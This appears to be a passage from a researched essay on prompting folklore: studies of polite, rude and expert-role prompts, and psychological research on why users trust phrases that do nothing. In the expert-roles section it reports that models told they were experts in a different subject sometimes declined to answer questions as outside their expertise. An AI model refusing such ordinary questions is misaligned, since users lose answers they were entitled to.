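This is the best evidence here that emotion might help with writing, but it has several weaknesses. Bernays and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants, mostly because they hadn't asked for the specified kind of statement. The comparisons between groups appear to count each person's two rounds of improvement as separate observations, the same problem as with repeated runs. Raters didn't know which group a person belonged to, but they may have seen the praise or anger, because they also judged whether people had expressed the right emotion. Participants also wrote their own messages, so someone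 told to praise a draft may have mentioned what was good about it, which is useful feedback even without the warmth.

Encouraging remarks in a prompt may make a chatbot's feedback more positive, which a user could mistake for a better answer. In a smaller study, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure remarks to prompts for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on factual questions changed by about two points at most, and they ran no significance tests. When they asked for feedback on maths solutions and included encouraging remarks written by an AI model, the feedback was more positive than usual in about 73% of comparisons. GPT-4o mini also judged which feedback was more positive, so the figure needs checking with human readers or another model.

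### Expert roles

Prompts that assign the chatbot a role, such as "You are a world-class physicist", are among the most widely recommended openings, and chatbot makers have encouraged users to write them. Researchers at the Wharton business school tested such prompts on six models, using one set of nearly 200 PhD-level questions and another of 300 similarly hard ones. Some prompts told the model it was an expert in the question's subject, while others told it that it was an expert in a different subject, a layperson or a child.

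Knowledge at Wharton reports no consistent gain from assigning models expert roles. Some models improved slightly, but matching the expert to the subject made little difference. Asking for answers like a toddler's lowered accuracy on four of the six models. When the expert role didn't match the question, models sometimes declined to answer because the question was outside their expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

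An earlier replication attempt had a similar result. *ExpertPrompting*, a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues, had claimed that expert descriptions could "drastically" improve answers. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on a set of reasoning benchmarks and found an average improvement of 1%, with a p-value of 0.21. The original claim was based on ratings of overall answer quality, so both results could be right if expert roles make answers look better without making more of them correct.

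A test without a significant result doesn't prove that a phrase has no effect. Miller gives an example that compares two models on 198 questions, with ten answers to each. Under his assumptions, the test would reliably detect only gaps of 7.5 points or more. Even with unlimited answers to each question, the smallest reliably detectable gap would be about 6.6 points by the same formula. The Wharton test could probably detect smaller gaps, because one model's answers to two prompts usually agree more often than two different models' answers do. It is good evidence against the large improvement that the advice implies, but it could have missed a gain of a point or two.

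Telling a model that it is an expert can add depth to its answers to open-ended questions but make them less clear. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 such questions and a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Telling GPT-4o mini that it was an expert in the field barely changed the average score (4.39 to 4.37), but depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72.

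Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the request. Plain prompts scored higher on questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation (4.44 against 4.33). On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the expert role scored about the same (4.39 against 4.38). A model graded the answers, so some of the extra depth may just be professional vocabulary.

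*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar split. Every expert role the researchers tried lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, long expert descriptions raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and role-play.

### Tricks that held up

Some tricks have passed controlled tests. The clearest example is asking for step-by-step reasoning, at least for models that don't reason by default. GPT-4o scored about 81% on 570 MMLU questions when it could give only a letter and about 88% when it had to show its reasoning. These scores come from separate studies that used different openings, so the difference may not be due to reasoning alone. It is still several times larger than the gap between the best and worst tones in either study.

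Tests also found that repeating the whole prompt helped models that weren't reasoning. A third copy often improved results substantially on the two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to favour the method, but it made little difference on most others.

Another trick is to tell the model exactly how to format its answer. When Meincke and colleagues removed this instruction, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for the smaller GPT-4o mini. They found no such effect when they required correct answers in at least 51 attempts instead. The instruction therefore seems to have made the models more consistent on questions they could usually answer, without increasing the number of such questions.

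Two of these three tricks have an explanation based on how the models compute their answers, which predicts where the tricks should stop working. Nobody has offered an equally specific explanation of when an insult should help.

### What the tests leave out

Researchers often use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark, but few people use chatbots mainly to answer them. A user who wants a livelier speech or a kinder letter may get it by giving the chatbot a role or changing the tone. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that personas are "still immensely useful" for this reason. The accuracy tests don't contradict him, because they didn't measure style.

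Another difficulty in testing creative work is that the best result can matter more than the average. If someone asks for ten ideas and uses one, a phrase that makes the ideas more varied could be useful even if it makes most of them worse. None of the studies of tone measured this.

The tests also didn't cover long tasks, such as writing a program over several hours. Bernays and colleagues, for example, allowed only two rounds of revision. In a long task, the effect of a small early change could grow, or the model could notice a mistake and correct it, so results from single questions don't show whether a trick would matter more or less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotion could matter more in longer conversations.

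Some tests were also too easy to show whether a trick worked. On Dobariya and Kumar's 50 questions, ChatGPT-5-nano scored between 99.2% and 99.6% in February 2026 whatever the tone, which left almost no room for insults to raise its score. The same model's scores varied by 11 points across tones on the harder MMLU questions, so its near-perfect results on the easy set didn't mean that it ignored tone.

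Accuracy tests also don't measure how a prompting habit affects the user. After using GPT-4o, participants in Bernays and colleagues' experiment wrote an email to an imaginary employee who had forgotten a safety check. Raters scored the emails' hostility from 1 to 5. The average was 2.08 for people who had blamed the chatbot and 1.21 for people who had praised it. That comparison had no neutral group, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from blame making people harsher and how much from praise making them kinder.

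### How many tasks a fair test needs

Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of someone's tasks right, and a phrase would raise that to 82%. That would be worth having, and it is about the size of effect that most of these studies were looking for. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the phrase does nothing, the number of tasks needed for each version of the prompt is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

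The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much results vary from task to task, and 0.02 is the improvement. Because the formula squares the improvement, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

The test needs 12,000 tasks, 6,000 for each version. Someone who gives a chatbot 20 tasks a day would need 600 days to finish. They would also have to use the phrase on a random half of the tasks and mark every answer by the same standard. The tasks must be independent, so asking one question 6,000 times would not work.

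Running every task with both versions of the prompt is more efficient, because a task that is easy or hard with one is usually easy or hard with the other. If the phrase corrects 4% of answers and spoils 2%, the net gain is the same two points, and about 1,200 tasks are enough. Running each task twice would take roughly 120 days at 20 runs a day. If the phrase corrects 10% and spoils 8%, the net gain is still two points, but the test needs about 3,500 tasks because more of the changes cancel out.

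Big effects are much easier to detect. If a phrase raised the success rate from 80% to 90%, about 200 separate tasks for each version would be enough to show it, and the same user could finish in 20 days.

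## How one user comes to trust a phrase that does nothing

Few people will run thousands of tasks to check one phrase, so most judge it by what happens when they use it. Psychologists have studied for decades how such judgements go wrong, most famously in an experiment with pigeons.

### Skinner's pigeons

*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (B. F. Skinner, 1948) describes an experiment on eight pigeons kept at 75% of their well-fed weight. Each was put in a cage for a few minutes a day, where a clock swung a food hopper within reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the birds developed habits so clear that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feeds, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

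Skinner attributed the behavior to accidental reward. A bird does more of whatever it was doing when the food arrived, so the next delivery is more likely to coincide with the same action. Such a habit could be very persistent. One bird that got food once a minute developed a sideways hop. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped hopping.

He compared the birds to card players who have rituals for changing their luck. A few coincidences can start such a ritual and keep it going through many failures. On this account, someone who adds "This will be fun!" to a prompt and gets a good answer is like the pigeon if the answer would have been just as good without the phrase.

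Later researchers kept more detailed records and saw less variety. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, had an observer log what each pigeon did, second by second. Once their behavior had settled, all four birds that got free food every 12 seconds pecked the wall around the hopper just before the food came. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, reports that in one bird, pecking abruptly replaced what it had been doing just before food. This contradicts Skinner's account, because accidental reward should have strengthened the old habit.

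*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) also found that different birds behaved almost identically, although these birds didn't peck the wall. They stepped from side to side along it, bobbed their heads and bumped it with their breasts. When the hopper was in the middle of the floor, the birds circled instead, much as pigeons do when they look for food on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the regular feeding brought out parts of the species' normal feeding behaviour.

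Skinner wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, "I am quite sure of my original observation," and added that he had often repeated it in lectures. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubts that the later studies count as replications, because they focus on settled behaviour. But Timberlake and Lucas saw the wall-directed movements within the first two daily sessions.

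If they are right, accidental reward explains poorly where the pigeons' habits came from. It may not explain where prompting habits come from either, since people bring many of them from ordinary conversation. Skinner allowed for something similar when he described bowlers who twist an arm after letting go of the ball, a movement that would have changed the ball's direction a moment earlier. He was interested in why such a habit lasts, not why the bowler chose that movement. Good results that happen to follow a phrase could likewise keep people using it, whatever first suggested it.

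### People in the pigeon's position

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put 20 students one at a time in a booth with three levers and a counter, without asking them to do anything specific. The points they received arrived on a schedule that didn't depend on what they did. Three students developed persistent superstitions. One repeatedly made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones. Another touched things around the booth, then jumped to touch the ceiling with her slipper, after points had happened to arrive while she was doing these things.

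Most of the students developed no consistent habit, so accidental reward isn't a very reliable way to produce superstitions in people. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) suggests that people may instead make up a rule to explain a coincidence and then follow it. That seems closer to prompt folklore, where the user often starts with a rule that someone else has already stated.

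They also describe an experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues in which some people tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen. Nothing they did had any effect. Those who saw the word only every six minutes, or never, were more confident than the other groups that they had found a way to control the screen. A user who adds "do not make anything up" to every prompt could gain the same confidence in the phrase if the chatbot seldom makes things up anyway.

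People can also credit a useless action with the result of a useful one. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, rewarded people for pressing one button and never for pressing another. Many kept pressing the useless button because they often pressed the working one soon afterwards and got a reward. Enforcing a delay between the two presses reduced or eliminated the habit. Similarly, a user who includes both "show your working" and "this will be fun" in a prompt gets a single answer, and has to delete one of the phrases to find out which helped.

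### Success that doesn't depend on the method

Organisations make similar mistakes. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call learning superstitious when it feels convincing but gets the connection between actions and results wrong. They mention technicians who form such beliefs about a new technology while working with it.

This often happens when success hardly depends on what people do. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine will fail, so a firm comes to associate success with whatever routine it already follows. In very bad times, nothing works, and good routines look as useless as bad ones. Even failure may not change minds, because supporters of a policy tend to conclude that the organisation should have pursued it more vigorously. Similarly, a prompt user who gets a poor result from "a very very beautiful landscape" can respond by adding another "very".

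Experience doesn't always correct these beliefs. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of US bank mergers, found that managers who thought their past acquisitions had been more successful tended to do worse on their next merger. The relationship was stronger among managers with more experience. Chatbot users get results much faster than bankers do, but they may find a business plan or an essay almost as hard to judge as a merger.

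### Fifty tasks

Suppose someone gives a chatbot 50 tasks and adds "take a deep breath" to 45 of them.

| | Good results | Poor results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Without the phrase | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The contingency is the difference between the two success rates:

36/45 − 4/5 = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0

The phrase made no difference in this record. But the user remembers the 36 good answers that followed it, and can blame the nine failures on hard tasks. The five tasks without the phrase are easy to forget, though the user needs them to work out the contingency.

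Five tasks without the phrase are also too few for a reliable comparison. If the chatbot always has an 80% chance of success, there is a 26% chance that it will succeed on three or fewer of the five. Compared with an 80% success rate with the phrase, that result would make the phrase seem to add at least 20 percentage points. There is also a 33% chance that the chatbot will succeed on all five, which would make the phrase look harmful.

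The user could get a better comparison from the same 50 tasks by leaving the phrase out of 25 of them. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, would fall from about 19 percentage points to 11. That is still too large for the user to detect a gain of two or three points.

### When good results are common

The 36 successes are misleading partly because the chatbot usually succeeds. Psychologists call the overall frequency of a result its outcome density. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) describes an experiment by Alloy and Abramson, who asked people how much control a button gave them over a green light. Even when the button did nothing, people credited it with more control if the light came on often.

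Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, tested separately how frequent recovery and frequent treatment affect people's ratings of a medicine that makes no difference to recovery. They showed 85 people sets of 40 fictional patients. In some sets, half the patients took the medicine and either 20% or 80% recovered. In others, half recovered and either 20% or 80% took the medicine. Participants rated how well the medicine worked from 0 to 100. The average rating was 24.9 across the two 20% conditions and 43.6 across the two 80% conditions. The frequency of recovery affected ratings more than the frequency of treatment did.

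A useless trick can mislead nearly everyone if they use it often and usually succeed anyway. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García‐Arch, Rodríguez‐Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) describes an experiment by Torres and colleagues in which a supposed cause was present in 36 of 48 cases, and the result occurred 75% of the time with or without it. Only 3% of participants correctly rated the connection at zero, and 87% rated it at 50 or more out of 100.

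People may wrongly credit a supposed cause because they underestimate how often the result occurs without it. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) told participants about a machine that gave a man electric shocks and had a light that went on and off. Shocks came 75% of the time whether the light was on or off. Participants estimated that shocks came 71.5% of the time when it was on, but only 44.8% when it was off. A chatbot user who made a similar mistake might know that 80% of answers were good with the phrase, guess that only 50% would be good without it, and credit the phrase with the 30-point difference.

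Poor estimates are only part of the explanation. When Ng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the light and the shock each occurring half the time, participants estimated both rates accurately but still thought the light had some effect.

### When the phrase is in nearly every prompt

Given the choice, people tend to use a supposed remedy more often than a good test requires. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) let participants decide which of 40 fictional patients would get a useless drug. On average, participants gave it to more than half, and those who gave it more often rated it as more effective. Belief in the drug could partly explain why they gave it more often, but when Shankar and colleagues set the frequency themselves, frequent use still raised ratings.

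Remedies with few side effects are especially easy to overuse. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey describe an experiment in which people gave a fictional drug more often if it had no side effects, and frequent use again went with a stronger belief that it worked. Adding three words to a prompt has hardly any visible side effects, so users have little reason to limit how often they do it. If a user saves the phrase in ChatGPT's custom instructions, every task includes it, so the user can't calculate its contingency.

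### Why better models could make this worse

If frequent success strengthens false beliefs, better models could strengthen them too. Suppose two people each add the same useless phrase to 45 of 50 tasks. One uses a model that succeeds 40% of the time and sees about 18 good answers after the phrase. The other uses a model that succeeds 90% of the time and sees about 40. The phrase doesn't change either model's success rate, but the experiments suggest that the second person would trust it more, because most of that model's answers are good anyway.

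This is an inference from experiments with lights, shocks and imaginary medicines, and researchers have yet to test it on prompting. A test could randomly assign people a strong or a weak model, let them choose when to add a meaningless phrase, and then ask how much they thought it helped.

The prediction could fail if people's standards rise as models improve. Levitt and March point out that when an organisation's targets quickly follow its recent performance, beating them becomes almost a matter of chance. A user who expects more from each new model might likewise be satisfied with about the same share of answers as before. Users may also stop looking for special phrases once a model's answers rarely disappoint them.

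Prompt folklore doesn't seem to need frequent success. In the Midjourney records, only about a quarter of image prompts seemed to satisfy users, yet stock phrases became more common over successive attempts. Frequent success may strengthen belief in a phrase, but people have more reason to try one when their prompts keep failing.

### How much of the illusion is real

Some of the effect comes from the way researchers ask the question. On a scale from 0 ("no effect") to 100, anyone who is unsure can only err upwards. Ng and colleagues gave half their participants a scale like this and the rest a two-sided one, which also let them answer that the light prevented shocks. After seeing the same events, the first group gave an average rating of 56.8 and the second 39.3. The two-sided scale reduced the illusion by almost a third, but the average rating was still well above zero.

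Both Torres and colleagues and Shankar and colleagues used one-sided scales, so their ratings are probably too high. Shankar and colleagues used the same scale in their 20% and 80% conditions, so the scale is less likely to explain the gap between the two. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues also found a strong effect of outcome density on a scale from −100 to 100.

Another possibility is that people can often tell what they caused but prefer to take credit when in doubt. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024) had 371 students click on a circle and then gain points, lose points or see no change. The click caused the result on half the trials, and on the rest the result came regardless. After some practice, the students correctly judged whether they had caused it about 80% of the time. They leaned towards saying they had, especially after gaining points.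 Gomes-Ng and colleagues conclude that some causal illusions may be only a bias towards reporting a cause. They add that pigeons in an earlier experiment by Peter Killeen could also detect cause and effect, judging about 80% of such cases correctly.

That is somewhat reassuring, but prompt users have less information than those students had. The students could compare the timing of the result with their own clicks, and they learned after every trial whether they had judged correctly. A chatbot's answer arrives after the prompt whether or not the phrase affected it, and nobody tells the user whether it did.

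### Whether instruction helps

Chow, Goldwater and colleagues explained to some participants why clinical trials compare treated patients with untreated ones. In a second experiment, they added three practice examples with feedback. Across both experiments, the instruction lowered ratings of the useless drug by about 7 points on the scale from −100 to 100. Their analysis suggests that this was mainly because people gave the drug less often and so saw more of what happened without it. When recovery was common, people who had received the instruction still thought, on average, that the drug worked.

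In a later experiment, they showed all the results on one screen, and the instruction reduced the illusion directly. A prompt user who keeps a table like the one for the 50 tasks might therefore benefit more from such advice than one who relies on memory.

More experience may not help by itself. García‐Arch and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people saw 288 fictional patients in six blocks. Those who gave no ratings until the end had about as strong an illusion as others had after the first 48 patients. Another group estimated after every block how many patients would recover with the drug and how many without it. That group's ratings fell slightly on average. About 41% of its members gradually lowered their ratings, while the rest hardly changed theirs. The original researchers suggested that the repeated questions had taught people to consider what happens without the drug.

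### When a false belief is a reasonable bet

Acting on a false belief can make sense if the action takes little effort. Carleton University's *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck* describes Foster and Kokko's 2009 models of superstition as a wager. A mouse that hears rustling in the grass dives underground in case it is a cat. Sometimes the noise is only the wind, but an unnecessary dive does the mouse far less harm than ignoring a real cat.

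In its simplest form, the bet is worth making when

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action helps, *b* is the benefit if it does, and *c* is the cost. Suppose that typing three extra words takes one second and that redoing a bad answer takes ten minutes. A user thinks there is a 10% chance that the phrase raises the success rate by two percentage points, and a 90% chance that it does nothing. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.02 × 600 seconds, or 1.2 seconds per task. Even a phrase that probably does nothing would just about repay the typing.

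But this calculation leaves out the chance that the phrase does harm. Diving underground doesn't attract cats to a mouse, but a threat lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points in one of Kumar and Dobariya's tests. If the phrase is as likely to lower the success rate by two points as to raise it by two, the expected saving is zero and the user has wasted a second. The bet makes sense only if the user has reason to think the phrase is more likely to help than to harm.

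Foster and Kokko's models also show that an animal with a limited ability to judge the odds for each pair of events may do best to treat false connections like real ones. Similarly, a user who can't tell which of six stock phrases improves a picture might sensibly keep all six. But as long as the string seems to work and takes almost no effort to paste, the user has little reason to test it by leaving a phrase out.

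## How useless phrases spread through a community

A user who never tests a phrase can still pass it on. In *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) studied prompts on CivitAI, a website where people share pictures and their own versions of Stable Diffusion. Between October 2023 and April 2024, the number of people posting prompts each month rose from 8,320 to 21,129. Over those months the prompts became more alike, as users adopted the same popular tags. The site's growth doesn't seem to explain this, because repeated strings of words followed almost the same trend in equal-sized monthly samples. They report that 40–50% of submissions were exact repeats, although their monthly totals give 40% in the first month and 55% in the last.

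Copying a tag can be sensible, as with "masterpiece" in anime generators whose developers built it in. But useless phrases can also spread by copying. Research on medicine and ritual suggests three mechanisms that could help them spread: reporting bias, repeated display and cognitive appeal.

### Reporting bias

People with good results tend to report them more often than people with bad ones. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) measured this bias by comparing Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet with clinical trials. Among reviewers who had followed the diet for about six months, 93% (64 of 69) reported losing at least 10 kg, but only 27% of the participants in one trial (19 of 71) lost that much. The trial participants discussed the diet with a dietitian every week for eight weeks, so they should have lost more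 weight than people who only read the book.

Fake reviews could produce a similar gap, but they would probably cluster at certain times, such as just after a new edition came out. De Barra and colleagues split the reviews from 1996 to 2012 into ten groups by date and found a gap of similar size in every group. Some reviewers may have exaggerated, but it would take a lot of exaggeration to explain the difference at six months, when the average loss was about 25 kg in the reviews and 7 kg in the trials.

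They found a smaller gap for pregnancy, an outcome that leaves less room for exaggeration. Of the people who reviewed herbal or vitamin fertility pills after about one menstrual cycle, 53% reported a pregnancy. In a study of women trying to conceive without such pills, 38% became pregnant in the first cycle. That study excluded couples with fertility problems, while many of the reviewers had already been trying for a year or more.

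Biased reviews also affected what people chose. De Barra and colleagues asked 100 Americans to pick one of two diets. One came with typical Amazon reviews, and the other with reviews selected and edited to match the diet's real effects. People strongly preferred the diet with the typical reviews. In follow-up experiments, more stars alone swayed them, but larger weight losses without more stars made no difference. If prompt users are similar, an excited post about a phrase may persuade more people than one with figures.

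Reporting bias could make a useless phrase look effective. Suppose 1,000 people try such a phrase and 300 of them get a good result, as they would have without it. If 20% of those 300 and 2% of the other 700 post about the phrase, there will be 60 favourable posts and 14 unfavourable ones, so 81% of the posts will be favourable.

The same bias makes a useful phrase hard to recognise. If another phrase did raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, there would be 80 favourable posts and 12 unfavourable ones, or 87% in favour. Readers would see a difference of six percentage points instead of the real ten, and both phrases would seem excellent.

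De Barra and colleagues also suggest that people may adopt the first remedy that two people in a row recommend, without comparing it with others. Two posts picked at random from the 74 would both be favourable about 66% of the time, compared with 9% if everyone had posted.

De Barra and colleagues prove that for any treatment with varied results, there could be a strictly worse one that looks better on average because of reporting bias. The table gives an invented example with two phrases, each tried by 1,000 users. In it, 20% of users with an excellent result post about it, as do 5% of those with a mediocre result and none of those with a bad one.

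| | Excellent results | Mediocre results | Bad results | Posts | Share of posts reporting an excellent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless phrase | 300 | 200 | 500 | 70 | 86% |
| Useful phrase | 300 | 600 | 100 | 90 | 67% |

With the useful phrase, 400 people avoid a bad result. Some of them then post lukewarm reports, while people who get bad results with the useless phrase post nothing. People could underrate an instruction about answer format in this way, because it seems to make a chatbot more consistent but not more brilliant.

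De Barra and colleagues expect reporting bias to help useless treatments when people rely on word of mouth, when those with poor results can go unnoticed, and when results vary widely. Image prompts meet all three conditions. Midjourney's profile pages, for example, leave out the attempts that members rejected.

Prompts also differ from diets in ways that could weaken the bias. A dieter waits months for a result, while a prompt user can try a phrase in seconds and drop it if it doesn't seem to help, although a few tries are a poor test. People may also be more eager to share a chatbot's funny failures than its good answers. The strength of the bias among prompt users is therefore uncertain, and the rates of 20% and 2% are only illustrations.

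### Repeated display

A useless remedy could also spread because people go on using it for longer. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, developed a mathematical model of this. A sick person tries a remedy, and other sick people see it and may copy it. In the simplest version, the first person stops displaying the remedy on recovering, giving up on it or dying. The average number of people who copy it from that person is

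converts = *c* / (*r* + *a* + *d*)

where *c* is the rate at which others copy the remedy while it is on display, and *r*, *a* and *d* are the rates of recovery, abandonment and death. A cure increases *r*, which shortens the display and reduces the number of converts.

In an example from Tanaka and colleagues, each user of a remedy wins converts at a rate of 12 a year while ill, and the illness lasts two months if untreated. If no one abandoned the remedy or died, a useless remedy would win two converts per user, while a cure that ended the illness in one month would win only one.

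The full model includes the fact that people abandon remedies that fail them. Useless remedies, and even ones that delay recovery, can still spread best when people recover quickly anyway and seldom abandon what they use. Similar conditions seem to apply to prompt phrases, because chatbots often give good answers without them and continuing to use one takes almost no effort.

In the model, many good remedies also die out by chance. In the simplest version, a remedy whose users each convert two other people on average still has a one-in-two chance of dying out after somebody invents it, because the first few users may happen to convert nobody. A good phrase could disappear in the same way before enough people had seen it.

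For prompts, suppose that people work on pictures in a public channel where everyone sees every attempt. After each attempt, a user either succeeds and stops, abandons the phrase, or tries again with the same phrase. On average, the phrase then appears

1 / (success rate + abandonment rate)

times per user. A useful phrase with a success rate of 0.5 and an abandonment rate of 0.05 appears 1.8 times. A useless one with rates of 0.2 and 0.1 appears 3.3 times, so newcomers see it nearly twice as often, even though its users are twice as likely to abandon it after each attempt. It would lose this advantage if they abandoned it at a rate of 0.35 or more.

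This calculation assumes that people copy what they see most often, whether or not it works. Tanaka and colleagues defend that assumption for medicine, where an observer can't easily tell whether another person has the same illness or would have recovered anyway. They acknowledge that if people strongly preferred effective remedies, only those would spread. They also suggest that the assumption is weaker for tools and ways of finding food, because observers can see the results. People can also see the picture a prompt produces, but not what the same prompt would have produced without the phrase.

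Users of early image generators typed prompts in front of one another on the Stable Diffusion and Midjourney Discord servers, as in the example's channel. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' Midjourney records, the share of magic words rose during long runs of attempts, so users who took many attempts would have displayed more of them. On CivitAI, users who resubmitted identical prompts in every month they were active made up 47% of the site's users but contributed 72% of its distinct prompts, so habitual repeaters can dominate what others see. But they may have repeated a prompt because they liked the pictures, in which case others saw it more often because it had worked.

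In most other places, people share a prompt on X or in a gallery after it has worked, while their failed conversations with a chatbot stay private. Tanaka and colleagues found that effective remedies do better when people continue to display them after recovery. They also tend to do better when the illness recurs, because each recurrence gives the person another chance to display the cure. Prompt users likewise return with new tasks, often on the same day.

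Suppose the example also includes a gallery where each successful user posts the prompt, and each post reaches as many people as *g* attempts in the channel. Users of the useful phrase succeed before abandoning it 91% of the time (0.5 / 0.55), and users of the useless phrase 67% of the time (0.2 / 0.3). The useful phrase then gets 1.8 + 0.91*g* displays per user, and the useless one gets 3.3 + 0.67*g*. The useful phrase gets more displays if a gallery post reaches more people than about six attempts in the channel. Since a popular post can reach thousands, repeated display probably does little to spread useless phrases outside public channels.

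### Cognitive appeal

Some practices seem likely to work before anyone has tested them. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this appeal can keep a bad method in use even when people copy whoever did best.

In the experiment, 480 people played a game about feeding nine plants. Players could use up to 16 doses of blue, yellow or red nutrient, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units per dose, respectively. The yield depended only on how many plants got at least one dose and on a random multiplier between 60 and 100, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue dose. Players knew that luck affected their scores but didn't know the formula or the costs.

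Each chain had four generations of three players. Each player made six attempts and then wrote advice for the next generation, whose players saw the advice and final scores of their three predecessors and chose one to learn from. In half the chains the plants were grey. In the other half they were coloured, which had no effect on the yield but suggested the obvious strategy of feeding blue plants blue nutrient and purple plants a mixture of blue and red.

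| | Grey plants | Coloured plants |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score per generation | +17.23 | +2.72 (not significant) |
| Players who chose the highest scorer | 72% | 78% |
| Different solutions in six attempts | 5.43 | 4.61 |
| Most common solution passed on | 7 of 240 | 38 of 240 |

With coloured plants, the most common solution was to match the colours. Under the game's rules, that took 98 units instead of 18, so it scored 80 points less on average. Luck could easily hide this difference, because the random number alone can change the score by as much as 360 points when a player feeds all nine plants. A player who matched colours would outscore one who used the best solution about 30% of the time.

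Both groups faced the same amount of luck, so luck can't explain why only the grey group clearly improved. Copying the highest scorer didn't help the coloured group much because the players' solutions were too similar. When all three predecessors recommend matching colours, so does the best scorer among them. The estimates are uncertain enough that the group with coloured plants may have improved modestly, but the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.036).

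Saral and colleagues also ran an earlier version in which players saw only the advice, not the scores. Neither group improved significantly. People who share prompts rarely attach anything like a score, so prompt sharing may be closer to that version.

In a prompt, the equivalent of matching colours would be a phrase that names or resembles the wanted result. "Masterpiece" and "award-winning" describe the picture the user hopes for, and "8k" sounds as if it should make a picture sharper. "Take a deep breath" describes what a calm person might do before a hard problem. If appeal affects prompts as it affected the plants, such phrases should outlast less obvious ones that help just as little.

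For image prompts, however, resemblance is often a good guide. Asking an image generator for "watercolour" tends to produce a watercolour, whereas plant colours never mattered in the game. People who expect "8k" to work are extending a rule that usually works. Resemblance is a weaker guide for chatbots, where the appeal of a phrase such as "take a deep breath" comes from its effect on human bodies.

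A useless phrase also has less of a downside than matching colours did, so users have less reason to drop it. Still, *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) notes that some generators accept only a limited number of tokens, such as 75, so a long string of stock phrases leaves less room to describe the picture.

Some advice spreads even though it has little intuitive appeal. Insulting a chatbot isn't an obvious way to get a better answer, and people may have shared the idea because it was surprising. Useless advice can also last without being intuitive. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues found this in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, in which 200 people tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Some people first received a misleading theory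 that the wheel goes faster when the weights on the vertical spokes are farther out than those on the horizontal ones.

Everyone then had five attempts, with accurate feedback and more money for faster wheels. Afterwards, 30% of those given the misleading theory offered it as their own explanation. No one in the group without a theory came up with it. The misled group tried about as many different wheels as the others, but mostly ones that fitted the theory. A newcomer who is told that rudeness improves answers might likewise compare several insults and never try a neutral prompt.

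### Explaining failure

A useless phrase is sometimes followed by a bad result, just as a rain dance is sometimes followed by dry weather. Hong (2025), in *When Rituals Fail*, asks why people keep performing rituals that fail. One reason is that believers can blame something else. The Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in a 1937 book, questioned an oracle by giving poison to chickens. When the oracle was wrong, they could say that the poison was old or the wrong kind, that somebody had broken a taboo, or that witchcraft had interfered.

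Hong argues that such excuses can be a rational response to evidence for someone who starts out confident. On this view a failure still lowers belief, though perhaps only slightly. For a phrase, the formula Hong uses becomes

new belief = *P* × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *P* × *q*)

where *P* is how likely the user thought it was that the phrase works, and *q* is the chance, if it does work, that everything else was in order. The formula assumes that a failure rules out only one possibility, that the phrase works and everything else was in order.

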